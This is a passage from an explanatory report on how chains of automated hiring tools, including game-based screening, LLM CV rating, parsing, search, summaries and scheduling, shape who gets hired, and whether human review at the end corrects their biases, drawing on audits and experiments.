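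Fuller records are scarce because each of the usual sources covers only part of the hiring process. An employer's files cover only its own applicants. Researchers who send out invented applications learn who gets a call back but cannot tell which tool or person turned down the others. Auditors who test an algorithm directly do not see what happens once a company uses it. Researchers could study the pymetrics data because the company agreed to share them, under a contract that let it remove confidential information but not veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will make other vendors less willing to share data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

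### Many employers, one vendor

More than half a million people in the data applied to more than one position that pymetrics screened. Their results show how decisions combine across employers, where an applicant needs only one success, rather than along one employer's chain, where an applicant has to pass every step.

Because of this difference, more people get through a chain when its two tools agree, as with the credential check and the search, but more people are rejected by both of two employers when the employers' tools agree. If each employer's tool passes half of all applicants, 75% pass at least one when the results are unrelated, but only 50% do when the tools always agree. Evidence that a vendor's models agree with one another is therefore of little use for judging whether any single company's chain is fair.

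The pymetrics models tended to agree. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% were not recommended for any, but this figure is much less reliable because it represents only about 21 of 522 people.

To find out how much of this was chance, Bommasani and colleagues asked, for someone who applied to firms X, Y and Z, how often three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, 0.418⁴, or 3%, of people with four applications would be rejected from all four. The study uses each position's own rejection rate, so its baseline is not exactly 3%. The observed rate of rejection from every position was well above the baseline for every number of applications.

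The agreement has at least two mechanical causes. First, pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. Second, 42 of its models served more than one company, and an applicant to two companies that shared a model would get the same score from both, though this happened to few people in the data.

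A third possibility is that some applicants were weaker and any competent employers would have rejected them. Bommasani and colleagues try to address this by reanalysing an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere was close to the rate expected by chance. They conclude that the extra agreement may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

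The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, which gave employers few real differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ in quality, so even a hundred independent recruiters would probably reject some of the same people. The pymetrics data show that outcomes were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from the vendor and how much from differences among the applicants.

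Because the models always produce the same output for the same input, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through every available model, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least one model. The least successful was recommended by 52 models, or 11%. Someone with those odds who picked ten models at random would still have about a one in three chance of failing all ten.

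Nobody applies to every job, so a more realistic version of the analysis let people apply only to positions that shared applicants with those they had chosen in reality. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Success would only mean that a recruiter would consider the applicant.

### The case for not worrying about shared algorithms

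In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that most of the concern about shared algorithms is misplaced, mainly because the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms employers use. If 100 people want 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Rejection by one firm also does not imply rejection by all, because once a firm hires the top candidate on a shared ranking, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. The intuition that varied algorithms get more people hired assumes that firms hire everyone above a fixed score, so that variety increases the number of jobs.

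Using different algorithms may also be no better for the people who miss out. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. If each firm hires only its top choice, B gets no job despite ranking second at both. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets no job.

Hedden and Raghavan find that whether shared algorithms could shut out a whole racial group depends on what one assumes. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one algorithm guarantees that a group is excluded, and using a variety might prevent this. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out entirely, whereas a mixture could still exclude one by accident. They add that discrimination is easier to find when everyone uses the same algorithm. The pymetrics study supports this point, since it was possible only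 because one company held the records of 156 employers.

They concede that independent algorithms collectively use more information than a shared one. In their simulations, firms that made separate estimates of candidates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Shared information can also make recruiters miss a good candidate because the first few happened to scroll past. A single algorithm that combined all the separate estimates did best at hiring good people, but they doubt that one would be easy to build.

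Hedden and Raghavan's argument about quantity is sound, and a useful correction to the 4% figure, which doesn't measure how many people end up unemployed. It does not affect the findings on race, because adverse impact in one position doesn't depend on whether other employers use the same vendor. Their answer on long-term exclusion fits pymetrics poorly. They expect any decent algorithm to respond to new credentials and recent performance, but an applicant who gained a qualification in March would still have the game results from January.

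The number of hires may not be fixed either, at least in the short run. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, show mathematically how firms that see the same scores pursue the same candidates. Suppose two firms can interview one person each. The best candidate has a 90% chance of passing and would get the same result at either firm. The next best has an 80% chance. Together, the firms can expect 0.9 hires if both interview the best candidate and 1.7 if each interviews a different one.

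Firms have an incentive to interview different candidates without being told to. A firm has a 45% chance of making a hire if another firm also interviews the best candidate, but an 80% chance if it interviews the other candidate alone. Baek and colleagues prove that when firms take account of each other in this way, and each can interview only a small share of applicants, the total number of hires is close to the maximum possible. A sensible firm might interview the top tenth of candidates and the third tenth but skip the second. To do this, it must know how many rivals are pursuing each candidate. It would learn this very slowly from its own records, so the platform that supplies the scores would have to publish the information.

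Using different vendors may not avoid the problem, because their products can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions. They simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those CVs may have been poor matches. But on multiple-choice questions with known answers, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common.

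Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job, so the number of hires was fixed. Applicants who got jobs did better when every firm used the same model, because they often received several offers and could choose their favourite. Sending out more applications also mattered less, which favours people without the time to apply everywhere. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Employers did worse because they were less likely to hire the candidates whom human raters had scored highest.

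### Language models that read CVs

The pymetrics models scored how applicants played games, and their records end in 2022. An employer today might instead have a language model read and score CVs, a step that would replace the database search in the invented chain. The evidence on such models comes from experiments, in which researchers control what the model reads but no one's job depends on the result.

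In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether 14 models would offer invented candidates a phone interview for about 6,000 real job postings. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, which were typical of either Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, offered interviews to candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models released since then, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

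The reversal between generations rests on a single model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a historical trend. The variation among the later models is better established. Two of Meta's models, released four months apart, differ by almost three points. If a vendor switches to a new model, the bias in an employer's screening could therefore change or even reverse, and last year's audit would cover a tool the employer no longer uses. How much a two-point gap matters depends on what share of people pass. The impact ratio is 0.96 between rates of 50% and 47.9%, but 0.79 between rates of 10% and 7.9%.

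Changing only the name on a CV isolates one cause of unequal treatment, but real applicants from different groups also have different CVs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. It counted a candidate as selected if their score reached the model's median. For nine general-purpose language models, the impact ratio of the lowest-scoring racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. GPT-4o scored Asian candidates highest and Native Americans lowest, with Black and White candidates fairly close together, so a test that compared only Black and White names would not have measured its largest gap.

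All of these researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, so they have an interest in their own product's ratio of 0.957. More importantly, that ratio pools many jobs and industries. At pymetrics, the pooled ratio was 0.90, yet 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. Eightfold's product and the general-purpose models could also have adverse impact in individual jobs that isn't visible in their pooled ratios.

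Language models can favour CVs containing their own writing, a bias that does not follow race or gender. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested this with 2,245 CVs written before generative AI was common. Language models rewrote only the opening summary of each CV, and each model then chose between its own version and the human one. After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models had a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points towards their own summaries. At the top of that range, a model picks its own summary about 91% of the time. The models did this even when human judges preferred the original.

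The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four CVs from a pool of ten, which contained two versions of five people's CVs. Candidates whose summary came from the same model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The test is artificial because each candidate competes with a copy of themselves that differs only in style. In a real pool, differences in experience would probably reduce the effect of style. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text reduced its bias from 82 points to 61, and taking a majority vote between it and two small models reduced the bias to 30.

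Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) call *Can AI Judge You?* an audit of "deployment readiness", but they did not study a system in use. They tested four recent models on 210 AI-generated CVs for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing qualifications so that they knew which CV was stronger. When comparing two CVs, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. If a database lists applicants alphabetically and a model compares them in that order, it could favour applicants whose names come later in the alphabet.

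Scores avoid that problem, but models differ in the score that separates acceptance from rejection. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's own acceptances from its rejections, and found cut-offs of 53, 56, 73 and 73 out of 100. A candidate who scored 60 would pass with two of the models and fail with the others, so a company that changed its model but kept its threshold would change who gets through without anyone deciding to. Yes-or-no answers were the least informative. One model lowered its average score for a software engineer's CV from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but still shortlisted the CV every time.

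Group comparisons showed no average effect of names, including Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes, but individual scores could still differ sharply. After two CVs that differed only in surname lost the same two qualifications, one model gave Pooja Nadar 55 and Pooja Duraisamy 78. With a cut-off of 73, only Duraisamy would reach the recruiter. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the differences cancelled out on average.

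## Can a step that scores no one still change who is chosen?

The language models in those experiments rated or compared candidates, so it is no surprise that they could affect who gets hired. A parser or scheduling tool rates no one, but it can still change the result because a later step acts on its output. It is harder to establish how often this happens in real hiring, because most measurements of search and summaries come from laboratory tests, and the best-known study of biased scheduling comes from a medical clinic.

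### Parsing

A CV parser has to put the text on a page in the right order before copying it into a form. If it reads straight across a two-column page, it may splice a line about someone's last job into a list of languages. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs*, found that about 20% of CVs have layouts that break the normal reading order. Most of the team work for Alibaba, whose hiring system uses the parser they built. On 100 real CVs, they compared it with Bello, a widely used commercial parser, and with Claude 4, a general language model that received only the plain text. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a tool misses information or gets it wrong.

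| Part of the CV | Bello | Claude 4, plain text | Alibaba's parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Employers, job titles, schools, degrees | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Job and course descriptions | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Overall, Bello recovered 75% of the information and Alibaba's parser 96%. If each CV had 20 items to copy and errors fell at random, Alibaba's parser would copy 48% of CVs perfectly and Bello fewer than 1%. But errors probably cluster on CVs with awkward layouts, so more applicants than this will have an error-free record, and a minority will have a very inaccurate one.

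Parsers do worst on job descriptions, which also contain many of the words that recruiters later search for. In the invented chain, the parser sends any form it can't complete back to the applicant, but an applicant whose form is complete and wrong isn't notified. If the parser has lost the paragraph in which she mentions payroll, she passes the credential check but doesn't appear when the recruiter searches for "payroll". The company's figures will show that the search eliminated her, even though the parser's error was the cause.

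Even a sensible safeguard can change who is chosen. Alibaba's parser discards any job whose employer and title it cannot find in the original text, which keeps out jobs the language model invented. But if a scan garbles an employer's name and the model corrects the spelling, the same rule could delete a real job.

Zhu and colleagues did not compare error rates between groups of applicants or check whether the errors affected who got an interview. No published study appears to have done either, so an effect of parsing errors on hiring outcomes is plausible but unmeasured.

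### Database search

A search is a borderline case because it usually calculates how well each CV matches, even if the recruiter sees only a list of names. The crudest searches apply a rule without calculating anything.

*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. It reports that 48% of employers filtered candidates for "middle-skills" jobs on employment gaps of more than six months. Such a rule treats a gap caused by a difficult pregnancy or a spouse's military posting like any other. The survey also suggests how a company ends up with criteria that nobody chose. For these jobs, 72% of employers reused an old advertisement with few or no changes, so requirements piled up over the years.

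Most employers believed their hiring process filtered out people who could do the job but didn't match its description exactly. Counting those who answered "sometimes", 94% said this happened for middle-skills jobs and 88% said it happened for high-skills jobs. These figures don't measure how many good applicants the software rejected.

*The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) compares a keyword search with a semantic search, which matches meanings instead of exact words, in a simulation of 1,000 candidates whose wording often differed from the employer's. Of the 500 who were qualified, the keyword search missed 239 and the semantic search missed 51. The size of the gap depends on how much the simulation assumed the wording would vary.

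The semantic search also returned many more unqualified people. Only 61% of the people it returned were qualified, compared with 90% for the keyword search. The lists work out at about 736 and 290 people. A recruiter who read 100 CVs picked at random from each list would find about 61 qualified people from the semantic search and 90 from the keyword search. So the semantic search helps only if someone reads the longer list or the best candidates are near the top.

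Where a candidate lands in such a list can depend on trivial details. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job advertisement. They took the five best matches for each advertisement and changed only the name on each CV, to one typical of another race or gender. On average, 46% of these CVs dropped out of the top five. When they used the top 100 instead, more than 12% dropped out with every model.

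Some of this may be discrimination by name, but the models could be just as sensitive to changes that had nothing to do with race or gender. Seshadri and colleagues also tried swapping one White woman's name for another's, adding ten typing errors, and replacing line breaks with spaces. A parser could easily make that last change, so an applicant might lose her place because of how one tool passed her CV to the next. Many of the test CVs came from a language model and probably resembled one another, which would make their order easier to disturb. But in a set of public CVs, name changes pushed out about 25% on average across list lengths, compared with 32% in the artificial set.

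The choice of search tool can also affect who is found. In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 21 AI systems, including their own product, the same 691 requests to find people, such as machine-learning engineers moving into biotech research. Of the people their product returned, 90% appeared in none of the other systems' results. Their product found more relevant people than any other system, but only 24% of the relevant people found by all the systems combined.

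Three members of the team work for the company that makes the product. These systems also search the web, which has vastly more people to choose from than a database of 700 applications, so results from the database would overlap far more. If the user doesn't say how many people to find, the product aims for 20, so a default setting can determine the length of the list. This also applies to the invented chain.

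The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found in its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* (2024) that some search tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their application, or even just their name.

### Summaries

A summary doesn't remove any candidates, but the recruiter in the invented chain reads it instead of the CV. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether a candidate's name changes the summary a language model writes. They built artificial CVs from 1,073 career histories and the US Department of Labor's lists of what people do in each occupation, and matched each CV with three real job advertisements. Each CV appeared under eight names, typical of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Four models, all small or fairly old, wrote 982,656 summaries.

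Every summary was supposed to have four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the CV, and the fourth explained how the candidate's experience fitted the job. The models had to call every candidate "they", so a reader would generally see no sign of the candidate's name.

On average, summaries for different groups differed in length by less than one word and hardly at all in how positive they sounded, and the CVs generally supported the factual sentences. The summaries' fourth sentence varied more. Assessing one applicant for a chief executive's job, the model Llama mentioned "the ability to direct staff" when the CV carried an Asian woman's name, and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the same CV carried a Black man's name. Software that rates how active and decisive a person sounds on a scale from 0 to 1 gave the first version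 0.08 and the second 0.90.

Such cases did not show up in the averages because most name changes made little difference, and the few large differences went in both directions and cancelled out. The impact ratio can also stay at 1 even if many people move across the cut-off.

Nghiem and colleagues generated each summary twice under the same name to separate the effect of names from ordinary randomness. They then counted how often changing the name made a bigger difference than 95% of these repeats. In three of the models, name changes passed this threshold clearly more often than repeats did, but in GPT-4o-mini the rates were about the same.

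Two models also rated each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10, based on the CV, a summary written by the model Gemma, or only the fourth sentence of that summary. The table shows how often two versions of a candidate that differed only in name fell on opposite sides of a cut-off at 6.

| What the judging model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
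| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| The fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |

The judges consistently rated some groups higher than others when they read CVs. This difference almost disappeared when they read only the fourth sentence, but their ratings of individual candidates became more erratic. An auditor who compared only group averages would miss this and record an improvement.

Overall, ratings based on full summaries were slightly more stable than ratings based on CVs with one judge and slightly less stable with the other. But among the 10% of candidates whose fourth sentence varied most in how decisive it made them sound, 15.2% received ratings at least two points apart when judged from the full summaries, compared with 7.2% when judged from the CVs.

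The name did not always cause the change, either. Between 72% and 88% of the large changes involved candidates whose summaries also changed a lot when the model ran again under the same name. This doesn't help the applicant, but it gives employers an inexpensive check. They can generate each summary twice and have a person read the CV wherever the two versions disagree.

No human recruiter took part in this experiment, but Seshadri and colleagues did ask HR staff which differences between summaries mattered, and used the answers to validate their automatic measures. Across six models, they found significant differences by race in up to 20% of statistical tests and by gender in up to 3%. Neither study shows whether a recruiter would invite different people.

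A company that wants its summaries to stay a preparatory step could leave out the fourth sentence, which comes close to a recommendation. The rest of the summary could still mislead by omitting facts. Nghiem and colleagues checked whether the CV supported each factual sentence. That check could not detect omissions, though they did find that the kinds of task mentioned barely varied with the candidate's name.

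### Scheduling

Medical clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some use software that predicts each patient's chance of turning up and books two people into the same slot when one will probably be absent. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed appointments more often than others. When they applied the leading scheduling methods to the clinic's data, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

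In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) explain why with an example of five patients and four half-hour slots. A and B, who are not Black, will probably turn up. C, D and E, who are Black, have lower predicted chances of turning up. The most efficient schedule puts D and E in the same slot and C in the next one. If D and E both come, one of them waits half an hour, and so does C. A never waits, and B waits only if C, D and E all come.

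Suppose C, D and E each have a 60% chance of coming. If they come, C can expect to wait 10.8 minutes, D and E 9 minutes each, B 6.5 minutes, and A not at all. The prediction may be perfectly accurate and the scheduler never uses anyone's race, but the gap in waiting times appears only when the clinic combines the two.

Samorani and colleagues tried several fixes in computer experiments. Shanklin and colleagues report how much of the gap remained after each fix and how much it reduced efficiency.

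| Change to the system | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted chance | None | 14% |
| Predict without postcode, marital status, employment and similar data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group likely to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

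Leaving out the social data doesn't close the gap because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. The last repair, which changes only what the scheduler minimises and leaves the predictions as they are, works best. But it needs each patient's race as an input, which would be harder to defend in hiring, where the law restricts the explicit use of such data.

Interview scheduling would behave like the clinic's system only if the tool gave some groups different slots from others and the slot affected the result. A tool that offers everyone the same free times seems unlikely to meet the first condition. The European Commission regards interview scheduling as exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. But a tool could meet the first condition by double-booking candidates with a history of missed interviews, or by giving the best times to whoever replied first, since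 people on shift can't always answer messages. No one appears to have published figures on how many employers use tools that do either.

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) provides direct evidence for the second condition, from 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 at a large consulting company. Both organisations assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random, so a candidate's place in the queue had nothing to do with ability. Candidates interviewed right after someone who got a yes vote were less likely to get one themselves, by about 15% for the grant and 40% at the company. One extra yes vote for the previous candidate in one of two interviews cut the next person's chance of eventually winning the grant or the job by about 20%.

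Radbruch and Schiprowski think interviewers judge each candidate partly by contrast with the previous one. The effect was weaker after a longer break and stronger when the two candidates had the same gender or a similar academic background. Telling interviewers about it didn't help.

When interview slots are random, following a strong candidate is bad luck and not discrimination, because every group is equally likely to do so. A scheduling tool could make this disadvantage systematic, for example by booking all the applicants from one university on the same morning. Those applicants would face the strongest contrasts, while someone interviewed between two very different candidates would face weaker ones. It is unknown whether any tool does this.

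Scheduling can also remove people outright when none of the available times suits them, as happens to ten of the 40 in the invented chain. An employer could easily count who drops out at this point, but no comparisons between groups seem to have been published.

### Change the output, keep the candidate

A reader can test any of these steps by asking whether a different person would advance if the step's output changed but the candidate stayed the same. This test also covers the summaries, which a count of the people each step removes would miss.

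The new output has to be one the step could reasonably have produced, since any summary would fail the test if it were compared with a blank page. The tester also has to check the whole pool of candidates, because a candidate who moves into the top 100 pushes someone else out.

| Step | What to change | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Correct the forms by hand | Who appears in the search results |
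| Database search | Use synonyms, or another search tool | Who appears in the search results |
| AI summaries | Generate them again | Whom the recruiter invites |
| Scheduling tool | Assign the slots at random | Who attends, and whom the manager hires |

The first two comparisons need only a computer and someone to correct the forms. The others need recruiters, and a recruiter who has read one summary of a candidate can't judge a second summary of the same candidate afresh. The company would have to assign the different versions to recruiters at random. It would also need many candidates. If a new summary changed recruiters' decisions as often as a new name changed the judging models' answers, only about four of the 100 decisions in the invented chain would change, too few to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between recruiters.

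A different result shows that the step affects the outcome, so its errors matter and a reviewer should find out whom they harm. It doesn't prove that the step is faulty. For example, if someone corrects a form that wrongly listed a licence, the applicant should lose her place.

Some steps are harmless. Software that acknowledges applications or converts CVs to another file format without altering their contents won't normally change who advances. A scheduling tool won't either, if it finds a time that works for everyone and the slot doesn't affect the interviewer's judgement, though the evidence from Radbruch and Schiprowski suggests that the second condition is harder to meet than most managers would assume. Whether other tools change who is chosen depends on the rest of the chain. If only ten people apply and the recruiter opens every original CV, the parser can make its usual mistakes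 without depriving anyone of an interview.

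## Does a human decision at the end correct the chain?

In the invented chain, a recruiter chooses whom to invite and a manager chooses whom to hire, so the company could say that people make its decisions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The invented company could truthfully say the same of the 600 people its search left out, because no one rejected them.

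### Who is left to choose from

A person at the end of a chain can choose only among the candidates who remain, and can judge them only on what the earlier steps pass on. The manager can therefore reject a weak candidate the search put forward, since the interview will probably expose the weakness, but cannot bring back a strong one it left out. The manager has no reason to suspect the omission, because the 30 people who do arrive may all seem good.

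Some applicants drop out because of what a step requires them to do. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to different kinds of interview. Compared with requiring no interview, asking applicants to record their answers online with no interviewer present cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points. A live online interview cut it by 17 points. The recorded format put off the best-qualified applicants in particular, and women more than men. A manager who receives only the finished interviews can't tell that these applicants dropped out.

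### Following a biased recommendation

Within these limits, a careful recruiter could still notice that a tool's suggestions are skewed and choose differently. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 528 participants in the United States would do this. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally good. The fifth came from someone qualified for a different job. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

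Participants did this once without help and three times with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system but were set by the researchers. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group, and severely biased ones included candidates from only one group. Moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates as often as three real language models had in a separate test, or favoured the other group at the same rate. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

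| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and removed about a tenth of severe bias. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor made different choices when shown them.

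The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be with real candidates. The four qualified men were equally good, so a participant who accepted the advice wasn't choosing anyone worse. No one's job depended on the answer, either. Some participants also weren't reading closely, and picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials. The researchers excluded those trials.

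But near-ties are common in hiring, and AI tools don't reliably point them out. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them choose neither, but the models did not reliably do so. A recruiter who receives such a choice sees a recommendation with no sign that it was arbitrary. Moderate bias is also hard to spot from a few cases. Over ten decisions, a fair tool would favour White candidates about five times and the moderately biased one seven or eight times.

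Taking an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, may have reduced bias. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates picked people who defied the usual stereotype for the job about 13% more often. The University of Washington suggests that companies could include such tests in their training. The evidence that the test reduces bias is thin, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The overall effect also concerned which groups people preferred for which jobs, not how closely they followed the AI.

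### Overriding good advice and bad

Professionals may be more independent of AI advice. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a discriminatory AI system and others from one designed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

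In an early account, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) describes the same participants as largely ignoring the AI. Both descriptions can be right, because if each decision offered two options, someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it about half the time. In a later account, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

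How often people override a tool is therefore a poor measure of whether they correct its mistakes. To correct them, people have to override the tool more often when it is wrong. Suppose a tool judges 90 of 100 candidates correctly, and a recruiter reverses 20 of its judgements at random. On average, the recruiter will fix two mistakes and make 18 new ones, raising the number of mistakes from 10 to 26. The recruiter reduces that number only if more than half of the reversals fall on the tool's mistakes, which make up just a tenth of its judgements.

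Work cited by Bommasani and colleagues shows that recruiters do depart from rankings in practice, but it is less clear whether this helps. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues, who found that managers who overrode the results of a job test hired people who stayed for less time than those the test would have selected. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, but the employers presumably cared about it.

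Human reviewers also have their own biases. Avery and colleagues had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews. The AI's shortlists contained over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' and over 7 points more people from underrepresented racial minorities. Its scores were also at least twice as good at predicting whether applicants would have a job a year later and how senior it would be. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer influenced how they scored the rest.

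Career success a year later partly reflects what other employers like, so it is an imperfect measure of ability. Even so, if a company had let these recruiters revise the AI's shortlist, they could have made the list less diverse and less accurate.

### Why a balanced shortlist may not last

An unbiased manager can undo a correction made earlier in the chain. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for ten jobs, and their abilities follow the same distribution. To improve the balance, an algorithm shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women. If the manager ranks the applicants exactly as the algorithm does, the manager will hire the ten highest scorers overall. On average, these will be seven men and three women, the same as without the balanced shortlist. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's, the manager will hire five of each on average.

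This happens because the algorithm had to accept women with lower scores to fill half of the shortlist. It took the top third of the women but only the top seventh of the men. A manager who looks for the same qualities will notice the difference.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the size of the effect from records of about 799,000 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict who passed the initial screening and another to predict whom the hiring manager would advance after a first interview. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because CVs show technical skills more clearly than social ones.

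They then calculated what balanced shortlists would have done for jobs where most applicants were men.

| Share of women | Applicants | Shortlist | After the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All these jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

About half of the gain disappears at the first human decision. The loss tends to be greatest where the algorithm and the manager agree most, and their agreement is relatively high in engineering, where women are scarcest. A company that didn't know this might wrongly accuse its managers of discrimination.

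As a remedy, Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose keeping the equal split but shortlisting men and women whom the manager is likely to rate similarly. In their simulations, this produced the highest share of women among those hired, with little loss of quality. This approach depends on predicting managers' opinions, which is difficult. Given one candidate a manager advanced and one the manager rejected, their model ranked the advanced candidate higher only 68% of the time.

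The companies' records also had no measure of job performance, so the researchers had to simulate candidates' true quality. Managers might also change how they judge women once they learn how the company chose the shortlist.

By the same mathematics, a company learns more from two equally accurate assessments when they overlap less. A manager who always agreed with the algorithm would add no information. Yet companies often train screening tools on their own recruiters' past decisions, and managers often expect a tool to reproduce their judgement.

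### When AI asks the questions and people decide

The best evidence that people can decide well after an automated step comes from a field experiment in call-centre recruitment in the Philippines (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*). A recruitment company received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in three months. It randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

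In Jabarian and Henkel (2026), 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, and those hired were no less productive. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to hold worse interviews.

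Recruiters gave less weight to the interview score when the AI had held the interview. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score raised the chance of an offer by only about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 when recruiters had held the interview themselves. They gave somewhat more weight to a separate language test after AI interviews. This looks like sensible caution about second-hand evidence.

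The process also differed from the invented chain in ways that helped the recruiters. About 95% of applications qualified for an interview, whereas the invented company invites 4% of its applicants. The AI collected information without recommending anyone. Recruiters could listen to the whole conversation, and they had test results that didn't depend on the interviewer.

But the experiment can't show how many mistakes the recruiters corrected, because a person made the final decision in every group. It covered interviews for entry-level jobs, which used a fixed list of questions. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI probably suits structured, high-volume roles best. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

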